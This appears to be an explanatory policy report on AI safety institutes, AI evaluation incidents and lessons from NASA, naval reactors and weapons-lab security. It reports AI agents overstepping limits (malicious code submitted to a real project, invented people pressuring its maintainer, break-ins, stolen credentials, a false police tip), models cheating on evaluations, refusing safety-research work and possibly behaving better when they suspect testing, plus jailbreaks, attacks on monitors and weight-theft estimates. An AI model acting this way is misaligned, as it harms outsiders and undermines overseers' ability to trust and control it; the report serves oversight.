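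Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and count ten other countries with similar bodies. They warn that AISI depends on companies' goodwill, because no law requires developers to share their models. AISI isn't asking for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers agree on standards but doesn't seek to impose any.

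The American center, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. The department's AI responsibilities include evaluation methods, international standards and security risks in American and foreign models, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Testing is voluntary there too. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework that the White House completed in August.

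### What the institutes have found

OpenAI has described an unusually clear case of a public tester catching security flaws a developer had missed. It reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

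In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, single prompts that get a model to answer many different harmful requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems. By July a separate team was attacking the monitors that companies use internally to watch their models. AISI also found that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations.

Other work tracks trends that no single company is well placed to measure. AISI estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that frontier models can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of a human expert's time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revised estimate implies almost sixfold growth a year, up from almost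 threefold, and later models have exceeded even the faster trend.

AISI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a smaller lag than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

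A good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, though some models often refused to do the work. Less than four months later, a newer model took hostile action against real people during one of AISI's tests.

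### The July 2026 incident

AISI asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents could use the open internet because AISI wanted them to have the same tools as a human attacker. The developers' filters against hacking were off.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
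| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

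The nine runs don't give a reliable failure rate for Mythos 5. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs affected one another.

On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behavior had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others affected. It published its account on 4 August.

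AISI gives several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already had evidence that models would break the rules of its tests, because it had published its findings about cheating only a week before the incident.

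AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

It also investigated the model's behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said an attack would harm someone. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked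 in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while the instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation. In one case, software Claude published reached 15 real systems, and Claude obtained a security company's credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organizations had noticed.

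The earliest of the three incidents was from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January, that the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on American government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data access. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported the best-known case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an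 unsolved murder.

| | AISI's cyber test | Anthropic's cyber tests | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | Accidental | Part of the task |
| When it happened | 25–28 July | January, and from April | 18 July |
| Discovery or notice | Found on 28 July | Search began on 23 July | Police told on 7 October |
| Known effect | No harm found | Break-ins at real organizations | A false report |

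AISI noticed its incident within days, while Anthropic took months to find some of its incidents and 81 days to tell the police, based on the date in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The comparison makes AISI look somewhat better than it should, since AISI had only 122 runs to check. AISI had also allowed internet access deliberately, while Anthropic's cyber tests had it by mistake.

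Both responded seriously once they knew. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began and published the first results a week later. It then paused some training and moved staff to security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). After the October cases, it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had a separate incident on 29 July at Irregular, an outside testing company.

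The public body and the companies made much the same mistake by testing capable models without adequate limits on what the models could reach. Better monitoring will help, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in the company's incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A public laboratory that trained its own frontier model would run tests like these constantly, so it would face this danger long before it released the model.

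### The Space Shuttle's software and its two accidents

The Space Shuttle program at NASA, the American space agency, had both an outstanding software safety record and two disasters. The shuttle's flight software controlled the spacecraft from shortly before launch until landing. In 1996 Charles Fishman reported in the magazine Fast Company that each of the three most recent versions, about 420,000 lines long, had one error. A commercial program of similar complexity would have had about 5,000.

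About 260 people at a contractor, by then Lockheed Martin, maintained the software for $35 million a year. They wrote detailed specifications before any code. Adding satellite navigation took 6,366 lines of code and 2,500 pages of specifications. A separate team with its own managers tried to find the programmers' mistakes. When it found one, staff fixed the code, worked out what had let the mistake through and looked for similar ones.

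The Challenger shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching because the cold weather could stop the joint's rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice and the company's executives withdrew it. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

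A presidential commission also blamed pressure to fly more often. NASA wanted 24 flights a year and had managed nine in 1985. Safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but managers had come to accept the damage because those shuttles had returned safely. AISI made a milder version of this mistake when it kept allowing internet access that had caused no trouble with weaker models.

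The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers' estimates were nearer 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle flights, or about 1 in 68, ended in disaster. Feynman criticized the safety standards for the boosters and engines but said the software checks were of the highest quality, so the same public program had both good and bad practice.

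In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam had damaged the wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage, but managers didn't obtain them. The investigators found that NASA had returned to many of its old habits and was again short of time, because it had promised to deliver part of the International Space Station by February 2004. They recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

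Separate reviewers and a record of past errors would suit an AI laboratory well. Detailed specifications would suit only the conventional software around the model, because nobody can describe in advance every correct answer a general-purpose model should give. The shuttle programmers could also take their time over a change, whereas a frontier laboratory would have to release new models every few months.

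### Naval reactors

The Columbia accident investigators cited the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program as an example for NASA. By then the Navy program had operated for about 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. They praised its clear technical responsibility, intensive training and habit of asking for dissenting opinions. The program's director serves for eight years, far longer than most American officials, and its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters.

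A clean record puts a limit on the accident rate. If the chance of an accident in each reactor-year is p, the chance of none in n reactor-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well is:

p ≈ 3 / 5,500 ≈ 1 in 1,800

That is very good, though an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million would produce the same record. An AI laboratory would know much less from experience. After five years without a disaster, by the same formula, its disaster rate could still be as high as 60% a year. The laboratory would need good tests and close study of small failures, because a long safety record would take far too long to build.

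The Navy's record also shows that a public body can safely judge its own work in some circumstances. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license naval reactors. The Navy's propulsion program is responsible for their safety, while fleet commanders decide where the ships go, so a commander who wants a ship at sea can't relax its reactor rules. NASA's safety staff didn't have this kind of independence from the people who wanted to fly.

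The investigators chose the Navy as an example because it had done well, so its methods may look more reliable than they are. The US Army had its own reactor program, and one of its small reactors exploded in Idaho in 1961, killing three operators. Public control of a dangerous technology can produce very different results, even within one country's armed forces.

### Security at the weapons laboratories

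America's nuclear weapons laboratories have a worse record on security than on science. In 1999 a panel of presidential advisers led by former senator Warren Rudman titled its review *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The panel described the Energy Department as "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself." It blamed the security failures on confused lines of authority, years of ignored warnings and a culture in which scientists did not see security as their responsibility.

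One case from that time resembles the theft of an AI model. A scientist at Los Alamos copied nuclear weapons codes from a classified network to an unclassified one, mostly in 1993 and 1994, and investigators found out only in 1999. The scientist pleaded guilty to mishandling some of the material, and prosecutors never showed that anyone else had received it.

Congress responded to the panel's criticism by putting the laboratories under a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in 2000. The reorganization evidently did not solve the problem. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through fences at the agency's Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stored its enriched uranium.

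Contractors run the weapons laboratories, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends the same arrangement for a new AI laboratory. This arrangement helps with hiring but can blur responsibility for security. The federation notes that the Energy Department later increased its oversight of such laboratories, which led to complaints about micromanagement. The federation's review of experience with them suggests that the sponsor should decide what a laboratory must achieve and let its staff choose the methods. That is sensible advice for research, but Rudman's panel would probably not have applied it to security.

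### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run and can remove the safeguards. The files are small enough to move quickly. At two bytes per parameter, Marin's 535-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.07 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive. A 10-gigabit connection could send it in:

(1.07 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ ≈ 860 seconds, or about 14 minutes

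*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, from hacking to bribing staff. It recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, limiting who has access to them and preparing for disloyal employees. The highest of RAND's five security levels is meant to withstand the most capable states when stealing the weights is a top priority for them. RAND thought that no company could reach that level soon without help from national security agencies.

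The weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have the most comparable experience. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia run supercomputers on classified networks, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos machine for all three laboratories to use. They know how to vet staff, inspect equipment and separate computers from the internet. Most proposed public AI laboratories would start without this experience. The universities and scientific computing centers that have trained public models share their machines with hundreds of outside users, nearly the opposite of what RAND recommends.

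Intelligence agencies have still lost valuable digital files. In 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and the CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing them a year later. An internal review found that the unit that built the tools had put making new ones ahead of securing its own systems. Companies have also been hacked, including OpenAI, where an intruder got into the internal messaging system in 2023, though the company said its models were not exposed.

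Classified computing is also easier to isolate than a public service. A weapons simulation can run on a machine with no outside connection, while a chatbot has to answer people over the internet. One defense is to limit how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. If a million users each receive 1,000 tokens a day, at four bytes per token, the servers send out 4 gigabytes of text a day. With outgoing data capped at that amount, stealing 1.07 terabytes of weights would take about nine months, even if the thief used the entire allowance. A busier service would need a higher limit, which would allow a faster theft, and the limit wouldn't stop somebody from walking out with a drive.

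Strict security would also make a public laboratory harder to build. Background checks take months and rule out many foreign researchers, so a multinational project would first have to agree on whose clearances to accept. The laboratory would need its own cluster, or part of one that nobody else could access. It could not keep complete public logs of its work. Such logs have helped teams like Marin recruit contributors and recover when people leave.

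### Who should judge a public laboratory's safety

Governments have an interest in judging their own projects favourably. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body. A government that trained its own frontier model would have the same conflict of interest. In Britain, AISI is part of the technology department, which would be an obvious sponsor for a public model, so the same minister could be in charge of both the model and the people judging its safety.

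A government could reduce this conflict more easily for its own laboratory than for a company. AISI needs a company's cooperation to test that company's models, but ministers could make an outside tester's approval a condition of the laboratory's funding. The tester would need its own budget and the power to stop a release or a training run. Without that power, the laboratory might go ahead despite the tester's warnings, as NASA did when engineers warned about the cold before the Challenger launch.

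Public ownership would remove the pressure to make a profit but not the pressure to hurry. NASA had no shareholders but still faced pressure to hurry, and HealthCare.gov launched on a date that its managers wrongly thought the law required. A laboratory that governments founded to catch up with American and Chinese companies would treat those companies' releases as deadlines. Ministers would also want results before the next election or budget.

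Secrecy could weaken outside checks too. AISI published its mistakes within a week, and the shuttle inquiries could question witnesses in public. If a government treated its model as a military secret, it could hide a similar incident for years. The companies that own today's models can also hide incidents, but a state can make it a crime to reveal them.

Even an independent tester with full access couldn't certify a frontier model as thoroughly as the shuttle programmers checked their code. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. In one of its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, whether a company or a government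 built it.
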